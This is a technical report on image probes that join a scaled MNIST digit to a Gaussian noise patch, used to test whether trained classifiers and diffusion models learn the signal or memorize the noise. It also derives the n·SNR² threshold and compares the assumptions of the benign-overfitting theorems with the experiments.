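# Image probes with a controlled signal-to-noise ratio: testing whether a trained network has learned signal or noise

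## What the probe is and what it rests on

An image probe with a controlled signal-to-noise ratio tests what a neural network has learned from its training images. Half of each test image is a picture that determines the label, and the other half is a block of random values unrelated to the label. A typical image starts with a digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in greyscale, each 28 by 28 pixels. A researcher multiplies every pixel by 0.1, which makes the digit fainter but doesn't change the label, and then joins it to a 28-by-28 square of Gaussian noise (random numbers drawn from a bell curve). If the original pixels run from 0 for black to 1 for white, the digit's brightest strokes are now 0.1, while the noise values are typically about 1 in size, positive or negative. In *On the Feature Learning in Diffusion Models*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained networks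 on images like this one and called the collection Noisy-MNIST.

The half with the digit is the signal patch, and the half with the random numbers is the noise patch. In symbols, an image is

$$x = [\mu_y, \xi],$$

where $y$ is the label, $\mu_y$ is the signal patch that goes with that label, and $\xi$ is the noise patch, which the researcher draws afresh for each image and without regard to $y$. In the theory behind the probe, all images with the same label have exactly the same signal patch. Handwritten zeros differ from one another, so Noisy-MNIST only approximates this. The constant that multiplies the clean digit, 0.1 in the example, is the scale factor. Raising it strengthens the signal while the noise stays as it was, and in that sense the researcher controls the signal-to-noise ratio.

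A network can label all its training images correctly in two ways. It can learn the difference in shape between zeros and ones, which also works on new images, or it can memorize the particular random numbers beside each digit.

The noise alone is enough to fit the training labels. Assume 100 training images, the number in Noisy-MNIST, each with 784 independent Gaussian values in its noise patch. These 100 noise vectors are linearly independent with probability one, so for any assignment of labels, some weighted sum of the noise values equals exactly +1 for every training image of a one and −1 for every training image of a zero. On a new image, the same weights give a random number unrelated to the digit, and its sign is right half the time. *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that once the noise patch has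 more dimensions than the training set has images, a classifier that uses only the noise can fit the training set perfectly and still do no better than chance on new data.

Training accuracy is 100% in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them. Accuracy on new images is more useful, because if it stays near 50% on a two-digit task, the digit has little influence on the network's answers. But a network with high accuracy on new images may also have memorized the noise, and the measure does not apply to models that output images instead of labels. Han and colleagues therefore also looked at pictures of what their networks respond to and reproduce.

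### How a classifier learns, and what it can overfit

A classifier is a function from inputs to labels. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) describe the two standard ways to score a classifier. One is its error on the training sample. The other is its true risk, which is the probability that it mislabels a new case from the same source. Researchers can't compute the true risk directly, so they estimate it on test images kept out of training.

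A neural network uses adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn the pixels into scores. The loss measures how badly the scores match the training labels, and it falls as the score for the correct label rises. Gradient descent starts from small random weights, then repeatedly calculates how the loss would change with each weight and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss doesn't specify which half of the image is the digit and which is noise, so any regularity that lowers the loss on the training images can end up in the weights.

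In the networks used in this line of work, a filter is a list of weights, one for each pixel position in a patch. Ordinary image networks use much smaller filters and slide them across the picture. The network multiplies each weight by the pixel in the same position and adds up the products, which gives a large result when the patch resembles the filter. It applies every filter to both the signal patch and the noise patch, then combines the results, so no filter is reserved for one side of the image. During training, a filter can come to resemble a zero, the noise patch of one particular training image, or a blend of these. Cao and colleagues showed that in their model a trained filter is always its random starting point plus a weighted mixture of the signal and the training images' noise patches. Signal learning is the growth of the filters' alignment with the signal. Noise learning, or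 noise memorization, is the growth of their alignment with the particular noise patches in the training set.

In the classical account, overfitting means fitting the training data so closely that predictions on new data get worse. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, produced an extreme case by training an image network called Inception on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with the labels replaced by random ones. The network still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but scored 9.78% on test images, about what guessing gives. With the true labels and no extra measures against overfitting, the same network also reached 100% in training, and scored 85.75% on the test images.

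Zhang and colleagues then replaced the photographs with Gaussian pixels, and the networks fitted those too. They started fitting sooner than they had on real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because random images are further apart from one another than photographs of the same kind of object, which makes it easier to attach an arbitrary label to each. If they are right, a patch of noise is a nearly ideal feature for identifying an individual image.

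A network can fit its training data perfectly and still predict new data well, as the result with true labels shows. Theorists call this benign overfitting, and they call it harmful overfitting when a network fits perfectly but predicts badly. Sterkenburg and colleagues prefer "benign interpolation" for the good case, since "overfitting" already suggests poor prediction, but the older term is the usual one in work on signal and noise patches. In that work, a network overfits benignly if it relies on the signal and harmfully if it relies on the noise patches. Which of the two happens depends jointly on the number of training images and the signal-to-noise ratio.

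A network's confidence doesn't show whether it has learned signal or noise. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) found that networks that had memorized randomized tasks make high-confidence predictions on images they have never processed. Those predictions depend strongly on the random initial weights, whereas networks trained on true labels tend to converge on a common answer.

Another tool is the input gradient, which measures, for each pixel, how much the network's output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter while the trained weights stayed fixed. This differs from the gradient used in gradient descent, which measures how the loss changes with the weights for fixed images. Plotted as an image, the input gradient shows where the output is most sensitive. On a Noisy-MNIST image, half of this map covers the digit and half covers the noise, so a viewer can compare them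 at a glance.

### Diffusion models and the two meanings of noise

Han and colleagues compared their classifier with a diffusion model, the type of system behind many image generators. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes two processes in such a model. A forward process adds noise to an image step by step until only noise is left, and a backward process gradually removes it. To train the model, a researcher mixes a training image with fresh Gaussian noise in a known proportion and has the network estimate the added noise. The loss is the squared difference between the estimated and actual noise, so training requires no labels. Subtracting the estimated noise from the mixture and rescaling the result gives a denoised reconstruction, which is the model's estimate of the clean image.

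The word "noise" has two meanings here, and confusing them leads to misreading the results. The noise patch is part of the image, in a fixed place beside the digit, and its values for a given training image stay the same throughout training. The training procedure adds diffusion noise to the whole input, both signal patch and noise patch, and redraws it repeatedly for the same image. In an experiment with artificial data, Han and colleagues drew 2,000 samples of diffusion noise per image at every step.

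Suppose one pixel in a noise patch has the value 1.3 (this value and the random numbers below are invented). At the noise level that Han and colleagues mainly used, the procedure multiplies the pixel's value by 0.82 and adds 0.57 times a fresh random number. If the random number is −0.7, the network receives 0.67; if the next one is 0.2, it receives 1.18. The network's correct outputs are the diffusion noise, −0.7 and then 0.2, while the correct reconstruction is 1.3 both times.

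For a diffusion model, the noise patch is part of the clean image, so a perfect reconstruction of a training image contains both the faint digit and an exact copy of the noise patch next to it. When Han and colleagues write that the diffusion model learns noise, they mean this patch. A model that failed to remove the diffusion noise would also leave speckle in its output, and the two kinds of speckle look the same, so only a comparison with the original noise patch can distinguish them.

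### Where the signal-and-noise model came from

The use of noise to study memorization grew out of the random-label experiments. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) asked whether networks treat real data the same way as noise. They defined memorization as the behaviour of networks trained on noise, and compared it with behaviour on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In one experiment, they trained a small network for one pass through the data from each of 100 random starting points, and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. It got many of the real images right, or wrong, almost every time. When Gaussian noise replaced the images, error rates varied between examples about as much as they would by chance. This suggests that the network was using patterns that some real images fit better than others.

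Arpit and colleagues also gave random labels to part of the training set. Accuracy on clean validation images peaked before the network had fitted the training set, then declined. The networks learned simple patterns first and memorized afterwards. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, slowed the memorization with little harm to performance on real data. These experiments compare whole examples, some genuine and some corrupted, and do not test single images that contain both a usable pattern and a memorizable one.

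Chaibub Neto (2018), in *Detecting Learning vs Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, came closer to that situation by defining learning and memorization in terms of patterns within the training images. Learning is discovering patterns that are associated with the label, and memorization is discovering patterns that are not. Generalization is separate, because a network that has learned the right patterns will still fail on test images that lack them. Chaibub Neto called these notions "undeniably fuzzy", and they are for photographs, where it is hard to say where a coat ends and the background begins to matter. In an image with a signal patch and a noise patch, the boundary is a straight line between two columns of pixels.

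Theorists came to use such images because they needed data simple enough for proofs. Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, split each input into two components with different kinds of pattern and proved that the size of the early training steps determines which kind a network learns first. Both components carry information about the label, so neither is a noise patch in the sense used here.

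Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, introduced patches that are mostly noise. The signal is a set of features, such as a car's headlights, wheels or windows, each of which appears in only a few patches and is enough to recognise the car. In their worked example, the network first quickly learns one such feature per class, which is enough to classify 90% of the training examples correctly. It then memorizes the remaining 10%, for instance through their noise, and reaches 100% accuracy on the training data and 90% on new data.

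Cao and colleagues reduced the image to two patches, one signal and one noise, and proved that the same kind of network can overfit benignly or harmfully depending on how strong the signal is. Later proofs often use their version. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) adds some wrong labels to it and proves that, under certain conditions, a two-layer network first fits the correctly labelled images by learning the signal and later fits wrongly labelled ones by memorizing their noise patches. This parallels what Arpit and colleagues had observed, though the proof covers a far simpler network and far simpler images.

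At ICLR 2025, Han and colleagues extended the two-patch theory to diffusion models and illustrated it with MNIST digits. They reported that with a scale factor of 0.1, the classifier's input gradients fell mainly on the noise patch, while the diffusion model's reconstructions contained both the digit and the noise. At 0.5, the classifier's gradients moved to the digit, and the reconstructions still contained both. This reading of the pictures needs testing, because an input gradient measures sensitivity, not what the filters have stored, and because speckle in a reconstruction can come from either kind of noise.

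## Building images with a separate noise patch

Noisy-MNIST takes only a few lines of code to build. For the two-class version, Han and colleagues selected 50 images of the digit 0 and 50 of the digit 1, so the training set has $n = 100$ images. Each training image comes from four steps:

1. Take one 28-by-28 digit from MNIST and put its pixels on a known scale, for instance 0 for black and 1 for white.
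2. Multiply all 784 pixels by the scale factor $s$, which Han and colleagues set to 0.1 or 0.5.
3. Draw 784 independent numbers from the standard Gaussian distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and arrange them in another 28-by-28 square.
4. Join the two squares into one image of 1,568 values and keep the digit's label.

In symbols, the $i$-th training image is

$$x_i = [\,s z_i,\ \xi_i\,], \qquad \xi_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_{784}),$$

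where $z_i$ is the clean digit and $\xi_i$ is its noise patch. The squares have equal size because the network applies the same filters, each with 784 weights, to both.

These images depart from the theory in small ways. Han and colleagues' proofs assume that the signal vectors of the two classes have equal length and are orthogonal, meaning that their pixel-by-pixel products sum to zero. Real zeros and ones only approximate this. A zero is a ring and a one runs down the middle, but the two shapes overlap at the top and bottom. The proofs also remove any part of the noise that points along a signal vector, while the Noisy-MNIST recipe leaves it in. This should matter little, because a patch of 784 standard Gaussian values has a length of about 28, and its component along any given direction is typically only about 1.

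Han and colleagues also built a version with all ten digits, using 10 images per class and $s = 0.1$. The classifier again learned mainly noise, as it had with two classes at the same scale factor. The training set still has 100 images, so each digit shape appears in 10 of them instead of 50, which gives the network fewer examples of each signal to learn from. Han and colleagues don't make this point, but it means the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding classes.

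### Details to record

The strength of the signal depends on the pixel range as well as the scale factor $s$. MNIST files store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255. At $s = 0.1$, the brightest stroke has the value 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale but 25.5 on the original scale, which is much larger than noise values of about 1. Han and colleagues do not give the range in their description of the dataset. They may have used a range close to 0-to-1, which would better explain why their classifier scored only about 50% on test images at $s = 0.1$. Some researchers also subtract the average brightness from every pixel. This makes the black background negative, so the blank areas add to the strength of the signal patch.

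The choice of digits, the noise values and the network's initial weights are all random. If each has its own random seed (a number that makes a random generator repeat the same sequence), a researcher can change one and hold the others constant. Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization in the Low SNR*, fixed the seed that selected their training photographs so that they could compare training settings fairly. Similarly, if all three seeds stay the same when $s$ changes from 0.1 to 0.5, any difference between the trained networks comes from the strength of the digits.

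The noise patches must also stay the same throughout training. Many training programs apply random changes each time they load an image. If they also generated the noise patch at that point, the network would never receive the same patch twice, so it could not memorize it. It is safer to generate all the patches once and save them with the digits. Later measurements also need the saved patches, for example to compare a denoised reconstruction with the original noise.

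Test images need noise patches that don't occur in the training set. Otherwise, a network that had memorized the noise would tend to give the label of the training image the noise came from, and test accuracy would depend on how the researcher had paired digits with noise. Reusing training noise deliberately could still serve as an extra check, though this is a suggestion, not a published result. The researcher would place the noise patch from a training image of a zero beside a new image of a one. The network should label the combined image "zero" if it relies on the noise and "one" if it relies on the digit.

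### Noise in the border

Joining a square of noise to an MNIST digit makes the image twice as long as usual. Putting the noise in the border keeps the usual format and covers little of the digit, because MNIST digits leave the edge of the frame almost blank. In *Unveil Benign Overfitting for Transformer in Vision*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a 4-pixel-wide band of Gaussian noise to the outer region of MNIST images. If the band lies inside the 28-by-28 frame, it fills 384 pixels and leaves a 20-by-20 square for the digit. They trained a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into tiles and learns how much weight to give each one.

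Jiang and colleagues multiplied the original image and the noise by separate factors. They report an SNR of 0.2 for factors of 1/6 (image) and 5/6 (noise), and 2.0 for factors of 2/3 and 1/3. Each SNR is the ratio of the two factors, not of the lengths of the signal and noise vectors. The training sets had between 3,000 and 8,400 images, and the networks' predictions on new images improved as either the number of training images or the SNR increased.

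That result fits the theory, but it is a weak test of memorization through noise because the border has only 384 noise values for at least 3,000 images. A weighted sum of so few values almost certainly can't fit arbitrary labels, whereas in Noisy-MNIST it can. This counting argument is not in the paper, and it assumes a rule that is linear in the noise. A transformer can use other rules and may still memorize, but the border lacks the easy linear solution that the noise patch in Noisy-MNIST provides.

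Huang and colleagues used a border design with far fewer images, training on 100 zeros and ones and testing on 200. They describe the scale more exactly. The original pixels ran from 0 to 255, the normalization factor was 80, and the noise had a standard deviation of 5. If the factor divides the pixel values, the brightest strokes have a value of about 3.2, somewhat less than a typical noise value. They also varied the normalization factor from 60 to 140 and the noise level from 4 to 8, which shows whether a finding depends on one choice of contrast. Under the same assumption, the brightest stroke ranges from slightly above the noise level to less than a quarter of it.

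The border has a practical drawback for networks with small sliding filters. Near the boundary, a filter covers both digit and noise pixels, so the network's response there depends on both. An ordinary image network trained on Noisy-MNIST has the same problem at the seam, but only along one straight line rather than all the way around the digit.

### Noise in photographs

Results on simple images like digits may not carry over to photographs. Huang and colleagues added noise to 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, 100 from each class. They used the Fourier transform to express each image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad changes in shade (low frequencies) to fine detail (high frequencies). They then added Gaussian noise, at an adjustable level, to only the high frequencies and transformed the result back into pixels.

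The result looks like a grainy photograph, which is closer to the noise in real images. But the grain covers the whole picture, so a map of pixels can't show signal on one side and noise on the other. Because the Fourier transform is linear, a researcher could instead apply it to the input gradient and compare low frequencies with high ones. This method is a derivation that Huang and colleagues don't report. The division would still be rough, because the edges that help to identify an aeroplane or a cat are also fine detail.

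In another experiment, Huang and colleagues used two CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes and automobiles, and added noise to "a portion of the images". The phrase could mean part of each image or only some of the images, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess. The reported input dimension, 6,144, is twice the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph, which would fit a noise block the same size as the photograph.

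A simpler method is to replace part of a photograph with noise. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, overwrote the upper-left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10-by-10 patch of random values between 0 and 1. The patch covers about a tenth of the image, and test accuracy hardly changed. The researcher knows that the patch is useless for the task, but not which of the other pixels are useful, because they include both the object and its natural background. The patch can therefore show that a saliency map highlights useless pixels, but it can't confirm that a network has learned the object.

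To avoid the boundary problem, Kim and colleagues also advised readers to judge only the inner 8-by-8 square of the patch, where the 3-by-3 filters in their network's first layer do not overlap the photograph. The same margin would suit any of the designs with a sharp boundary.

### Noise mixed into the signal

The designs with a border, a corner or a separate patch give the noise its own place. The alternative is to lay the noise over the signal. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, did this to test methods that explain a network's decisions. Their images are 64 by 64 pixels and contain T-shaped or L-shaped figures made of four blocks. In the simplest version, each image is

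$$x = \alpha \cdot \text{signal} + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{noise},$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Before mixing, they divided all the signal images by one number and all the noise images by another, so that the two collections had the same total strength. Without this step, $\alpha = 0.5$ would not mean an equal mixture. After mixing, they rescaled the pixels to lie between −1 and 1.

The noise in these images consists of independent Gaussian values, Gaussian values blurred so that neighbouring pixels are similar, or greyscale photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. Blurring makes the background more natural, but it also lets a network use pixels outside the figure to cancel some of the noise inside it.

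Clark and colleagues chose $\alpha$ by trying 20 values for each task and looking for those at which the networks reached at least 80% accuracy on test images. An $\alpha$ of 0.03, which makes the signal about 3% as strong as the noise, was enough when the noise was independent and the figures were in fixed places. When the figures were thinner and appeared at random places and angles, $\alpha$ had to be 0.575, which makes the signal about 35% stronger than the noise.

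In a mixed image, each pixel inside the T is the sum of signal and noise, so when a map highlights one, the network may be responding to either. A diffusion model's reconstruction has the same ambiguity, because each pixel is a single number and an observer can't separate the two contributions by eye. Pixels outside the T contain only noise, so Clark and colleagues could measure how much importance a method gave to those pixels.

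They also noticed that when a T always appears in one place and an L in another, the absence of the T is as informative as the presence of the L, so they counted both places as informative in every image. The same applies to Noisy-MNIST, because a one has its stroke where the middle of a zero is blank. The signal patch therefore includes the black pixels around and inside the digit, and a gradient on those pixels is not a mistake.

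XAI-TRIS was not designed to test memorization, so Clark and colleagues trained on 36,000 images per task and, to avoid overfitting, kept the version of each network that did best on validation images. A test of memorization needs a small training set and must let the network fit it completely.

Separate patches are the better starting point for testing whether a network has learned signal or noise, because every pixel belongs to one or the other and the researcher can change either without affecting the other. But these images are less realistic than photographs, in which the object has no straight boundary and the background is often related to the label. A conclusion from separate patches therefore needs further testing on mixed noise or photographs before anyone applies it to ordinary images.

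| Design | Source | Training images | Place of the noise | Is the signal's place known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate patch | Han and colleagues | 100 | 784 pixels beside the digit | Yes |
| Border, large training set | Jiang and colleagues | 3,000 to 8,400 | Band 4 pixels wide | Nearly |
| Border, small training set | Huang and colleagues | 100 | Edge of the image | Nearly |
| Fourier | Huang and colleagues | 1,000 | Fine detail everywhere | No |
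| Corner | Kim and colleagues | All of CIFAR-10's training set | 10-by-10 corner | Only that it is outside the corner |
| Mixed | Clark and colleagues | 36,000 per task | All 4,096 pixels | Yes, but noise covers it too |

### Fixed or random position

Han and colleagues always put the signal in the first patch. In the theoretical model of Huang and colleagues, chance decides which of the two patches holds the signal. For the classifier in Han and colleagues' experiments, the choice makes no difference. Its score for class $j$ is

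$$F_j(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{r=1}^{m}\left(\langle w_{j,r}, x^{(1)}\rangle^2 + \langle w_{j,r}, x^{(2)}\rangle^2\right),$$

where $m$ is the number of filters for that class, $w_{j,r}$ is one of the filters, $x^{(1)}$ and $x^{(2)}$ are the two patches, and the angle brackets stand for multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Swapping the patches swaps the two terms in the sum and leaves the score as it was. It follows that training also proceeds in the same way wherever the digit is.

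Other networks do depend on position. A fully connected network has separate weights for each pixel position. If the digit is always on the left, the weights on the right only multiply noise, and the network could in principle learn to ignore that side. If the digit changes sides from image to image, every weight multiplies digit pixels in some images and noise in others.

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which each image stacks a digit, 0 or 1, and a block with a meaningless line pattern, with either one on top at random. They chose this design because objects appear in different parts of real photographs, and because the rest of a photograph often contains edges and lines like those of the object. They also made a version called BlockMNIST-Top, with the digit always above the pattern, and the input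 gradients differed between the two. Results with a fixed position are therefore easier to interpret. A random position is useful for a second run, but the researcher then needs to save the digit's position for every image.

### Fresh noise or a fixed pattern

The meaningless block in BlockMNIST is the same square crossed by lines in every image. Shah and colleagues confirmed that their networks did not need it. Accuracy on test images was 99.99%, and almost every prediction stayed the same when they set all pixels in the block to zero. They could erase one part of the image and leave the other intact because the two parts are separate.

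A network cannot use a fixed pattern to memorize individual images. If the block is identical in all images and always in the same place, the network's output varies only with the digit. In a network that sums its responses to the two patches, the block adds the same number to every image's score. Varying the block's position adds only one fact per image, namely whether the digit is above or below the block.

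Each image gets a fresh noise patch of 784 standard Gaussian values, and any two of these patches are almost orthogonal. Each has a squared length of about 784, while the sum of their pixel-by-pixel products is typically about 28, positive or negative. So if a training step changes a filter in the direction of one image's noise and raises its response to that noise by 1, its response to another image's noise changes by only about 0.04. The network can therefore learn to associate a label with one noise patch while barely changing its response to the others. Han and colleagues' proofs rely on the same property, treating the products between different noise patches as negligible.

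Random values alone do not guarantee this. If a program draws one noise patch and copies it into every image, the patch looks exactly like the noise in Noisy-MNIST but works like the line pattern in BlockMNIST. Kim and colleagues describe their corner as "a 10 × 10 random patch", which could mean one patch for all images or a new patch for each. As a control, a researcher can train the same network on the same digits twice, once with a single copied noise patch and once with a new patch for each image. The copied patch gives the network nothing to memorize, so if the input gradient still covers the noise half, memorization cannot be the reason.

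## Choosing the signal-to-noise ratio

The scale factor alone does not fix how strong the digit is beside the noise, so the theory uses a ratio of lengths:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\sigma\sqrt{d}}.$$

Here $\|\mu\|$ is the length of the signal vector (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values), $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each noise value, and $d$ is the number of values in the noise patch.

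The denominator is the typical length of a noise patch. Each squared noise value averages $\sigma^2$, so $d$ of them add up to about $\sigma^2 d$, and the length is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. In Noisy-MNIST, where $\sigma = 1$ and $d = 784$, this gives 28. The length varies little between patches because random variations in the 784 values mostly cancel, and about 95% of patches have a length between 26.5 and 29.5. Cao and colleagues rely on this small variation when they treat $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ as the length of every noise patch.

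A patch's vector length matters more than its brightness because a filter multiplies each pixel by a weight and sums the results over the whole patch, so many weak pixels can outweigh a few bright ones. Most of a digit's frame is blank, while every pixel of the noise patch has a random value. On a 0-to-1 pixel scale, a digit must be multiplied by about 3 to match the noise in length, which makes its brightest strokes three times as large as a typical noise value.

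### From the scale factor to n·SNR²

The quantity that the theory compares with a threshold is the number of training images times the squared SNR. For a clean digit $z$ and scale factor $s$, it is

$$n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2 = \frac{n\,s^2\,\|z\|^2}{\sigma^2 d}.$$

Every quantity on the right-hand side is known for Noisy-MNIST except $\|z\|$, which depends on the pixel scale that Han and colleagues did not report. The values below are therefore derived for three common pixel scales.

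On a 0-to-1 scale, MNIST pixels have a mean of about 0.131 and a standard deviation of about 0.308. Their mean square is $0.131^2 + 0.308^2 \approx 0.112$, so a typical digit has a squared length of $784 \times 0.112 \approx 88$ and a length of about 9.4. Many programs instead standardize the pixels by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The mean square is then 1 and the typical length is 28, which matches the noise, so the SNR equals the scale factor. This would fit the notation of Han and colleagues, who write the scale factor as SNR with a hat.

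| Pixel scale | Typical length of a clean digit | n·SNR² at s = 0.1 | n·SNR² at s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 9.4 | 0.11 | 2.8 |
| Standardized | 28 | 1 | 25 |
| 0 to 255 | 2,390 | 7,300 | 182,000 |

All entries assume 100 training images and standard Gaussian noise. The same scale factor can produce a very weak signal or one that overwhelms the noise.

The lengths are also averages over all ten digits, whereas the theory assumes equal lengths. A handwritten 1 contains less ink than a 0, so on the 0-to-1 scale its signal vector is shorter and its SNR is lower. A researcher can compute the length of every scaled training digit in one line of code and report the average for each class.

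### Where a classifier switches from noise to signal

This report uses Han and colleagues' update rules to derive roughly where the switch should happen. The derivation assumes two classes of equal size, identical signal vectors within a class, orthogonal signal vectors between classes, and negligible products between different noise patches.

Take a filter $w$ that raises the score for ones. Its alignment with the signal is $\langle w, \mu\rangle$, and its alignment with the noise patch of training image $i$, also a one, is $\langle w, \xi_i\rangle$. One step of gradient descent changes them to

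$$\langle w,\mu\rangle_{\text{new}} = \left(1 + \frac{\eta g}{m}\cdot\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{2}\right)\langle w,\mu\rangle,$$

$$\langle w,\xi_i\rangle_{\text{new}} = \left(1 + \frac{\eta g}{m}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n}\right)\langle w,\xi_i\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $m$ is the number of filters per class, and $g$ is the steepness of the loss. Early in training the network's outputs are close to zero, so $g$ is about 1/2 for every image.

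The 2 and the $n$ in the denominators reflect how many images contribute. Half of the training images are ones, and all of them push the filter towards the same signal vector. Only image $i$ contains $\xi_i$, so it alone pushes the filter towards that patch. Dividing the signal's growth rate by the noise's gives

$$\frac{\|\mu\|^2/2}{\sigma^2 d/n} = \frac{n}{2}\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2,$$

and the rates are equal when $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2 = 2$.

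The signal and noise alignments both grow exponentially. Each training step multiplies them by a factor greater than 1, because the network squares each filter's response, so a filter moves further towards a pattern it already responds to. A small difference in growth rate therefore leads to a large difference in alignment. If the noise alignment grows 1,000-fold in the early phase, a signal alignment with a 20% higher rate grows about 4,000-fold in the same time, and one with a 20% lower rate grows only about 250-fold.

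The signal also starts behind. A random filter whose weights have standard deviation $\sigma_0$ has a typical alignment of $\sigma_0\|\mu\|$ with the signal and $\sigma_0\sigma\sqrt{d}$ with a noise patch. The ratio of the two is the SNR itself, which is usually well below 1. To reach an alignment of 1 at the same moment as the noise, the signal has to grow faster, and the condition for a tie becomes

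$$\frac{n}{2}\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2 = \frac{\ln\big(1/(\sigma_0\|\mu\|)\big)}{\ln\big(1/(\sigma_0\sigma\sqrt{d})\big)}.$$

With the settings of Han and colleagues' artificial data ($n = 30$, $d = 1{,}000$, $\sigma_0 = 0.001$), signal and noise tie at $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2 \approx 2.7$. In their runs, the two were about equal at 3, the nearest value they tried. They compared the largest alignments, and with 30 noise patches, noise has more chances of a large alignment at the start, which would slightly raise the value at which the two tie.

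The formula implies that the threshold depends on the initial weights. If they are a thousand times smaller, the same data should give a threshold of about 2.25, which approaches 2 as the weights shrink further. Larger initial weights raise the threshold. For Noisy-MNIST, Han and colleagues used $\sigma_0 = 0.01$, so a typical noise alignment starts at 0.28 and has little left to grow, which puts the threshold near 4.4.

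This helps identify the missing pixel scale. With standardized pixels, the run that learned mainly noise is at 1 and the run that learned mainly signal is at 25, on opposite sides of 4.4. With pixels from 0 to 1, they are at 0.11 and 2.8, so the second run should also have learned mainly noise. Standardized pixels therefore fit the reported results better, although real digits violate the calculation's assumptions too much for it to settle the matter. A scale of 0 to 255 does not fit at all, because it puts both runs far above 4.4, where both should have learned mainly signal.

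The number of classes also changes the threshold. With $K$ equally large classes, each signal vector appears in $n/K$ images, and the growth rates are equal when $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2 = K$. For ten digits, the threshold is 10 instead of 2 if every class has its own filters. Han and colleagues' ten-class network shared its filters between classes, so 10 is only a guide for that network.

### What the theorem proves

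Han and colleagues' theorem on classification has two parts. It states that there are two constants, $\underline{C} < \overline{C}$, that do not depend on the size of the problem, such that the following holds with high probability:

- If $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2 \ge \overline{C}$, gradient descent brings the training loss down to 0.1 or less at a point where each class has a filter with a signal alignment of at least 2, while every noise alignment is close to zero.
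- If $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2 \le \underline{C}$, the loss also falls to 0.1 or less, but now every training image has a filter with an alignment of at least 1 with its noise patch, and every signal alignment is close to zero.

"Close to zero" means that the alignments shrink towards zero as the problem grows. The theorem doesn't give values for the constants or cover the gap between them, but its proof indicates roughly where the gap lies. For the first part, the proof requires $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ to be at least 2.5 divided by a lower bound on $g$, which means at least 5 because $g$ starts at about 1/2. The same reasoning applied to the growth rates in the second part gives a limit of at most about 0.9. The estimates of 2 to 4.4 fall inside this gap because the proof allows for the worst case in $g$, while the derivation treats $g$ as equal for all images.

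The theorem also requires far more pixels than any of the experiments had. Its conditions, which cover the classifier and the diffusion model together, require $d$ to be at least of order $n^7m^5$. For Noisy-MNIST, where $n = m = 100$, that is $10^{24}$, but $d$ is 784. For classification alone, an appendix reduces the requirement to about $n^4m$, or $10^{10}$. These figures omit constants and logarithms, which could not make up the difference. The same appendix requires the initial weights to be larger than about $n^2m/(\sigma d)$ and smaller than about $1/(\sigma\sqrt{d})$. For Noisy-MNIST these limits are roughly 1,300 and 0.04, so no initial weights could satisfy both.

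A large $d$ keeps different noise patches nearly orthogonal, and the proof also requires the sum of their inner products to be negligible. In Noisy-MNIST, a single inner product of about 28 is small compared with a patch's squared length of 784. But each patch has 99 such products with the other training patches. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about 280, more than a third of 784. If they all had the same sign, their sum would be more than three times 784.

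The theorem therefore does not cover the Noisy-MNIST experiment. It explains why there should be a switch and which quantity should control it, but it takes an experiment to find out whether a particular network with 784-pixel patches switches, and at what value of that quantity.

### How the threshold changes with the network

The power in $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is 2 because Han and colleagues chose a network that squares each filter's response. Cao and colleagues studied networks that set negative responses to zero and raise positive ones to a power $q$ greater than 2. For these networks, the deciding quantity is $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^q$, apart from logarithmic factors. The higher power makes a filter's growth depend more on its starting alignment, so the signal's late start is a greater disadvantage. In their theorems, the time to learn the signal is proportional to $1/\|\mu\|^q$ and the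 time to memorize the noise is proportional to $n/(\sigma\sqrt{d})^q$. Dividing the second by the first gives $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^q$.

The difference is large when the signal is weak. At an SNR of 0.1, a network that squares its responses needs on the order of 100 training images to learn the signal, and one that cubes them needs on the order of 1,000.

Most practical networks use the plain ReLU, which sets negative responses to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023) analysed this case with a small fraction $p$ of wrong labels in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*. If $n\|\mu\|^4$ is sufficiently larger than $\sigma^4 d$, the error on new images is close to $p$, the lowest possible. If it is sufficiently smaller, the error is at least $p + 0.1$. The ratio of these two quantities is $n\cdot d\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^4$, so the result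 depends on the number of pixels $d$ as well as on $n$ and the SNR.

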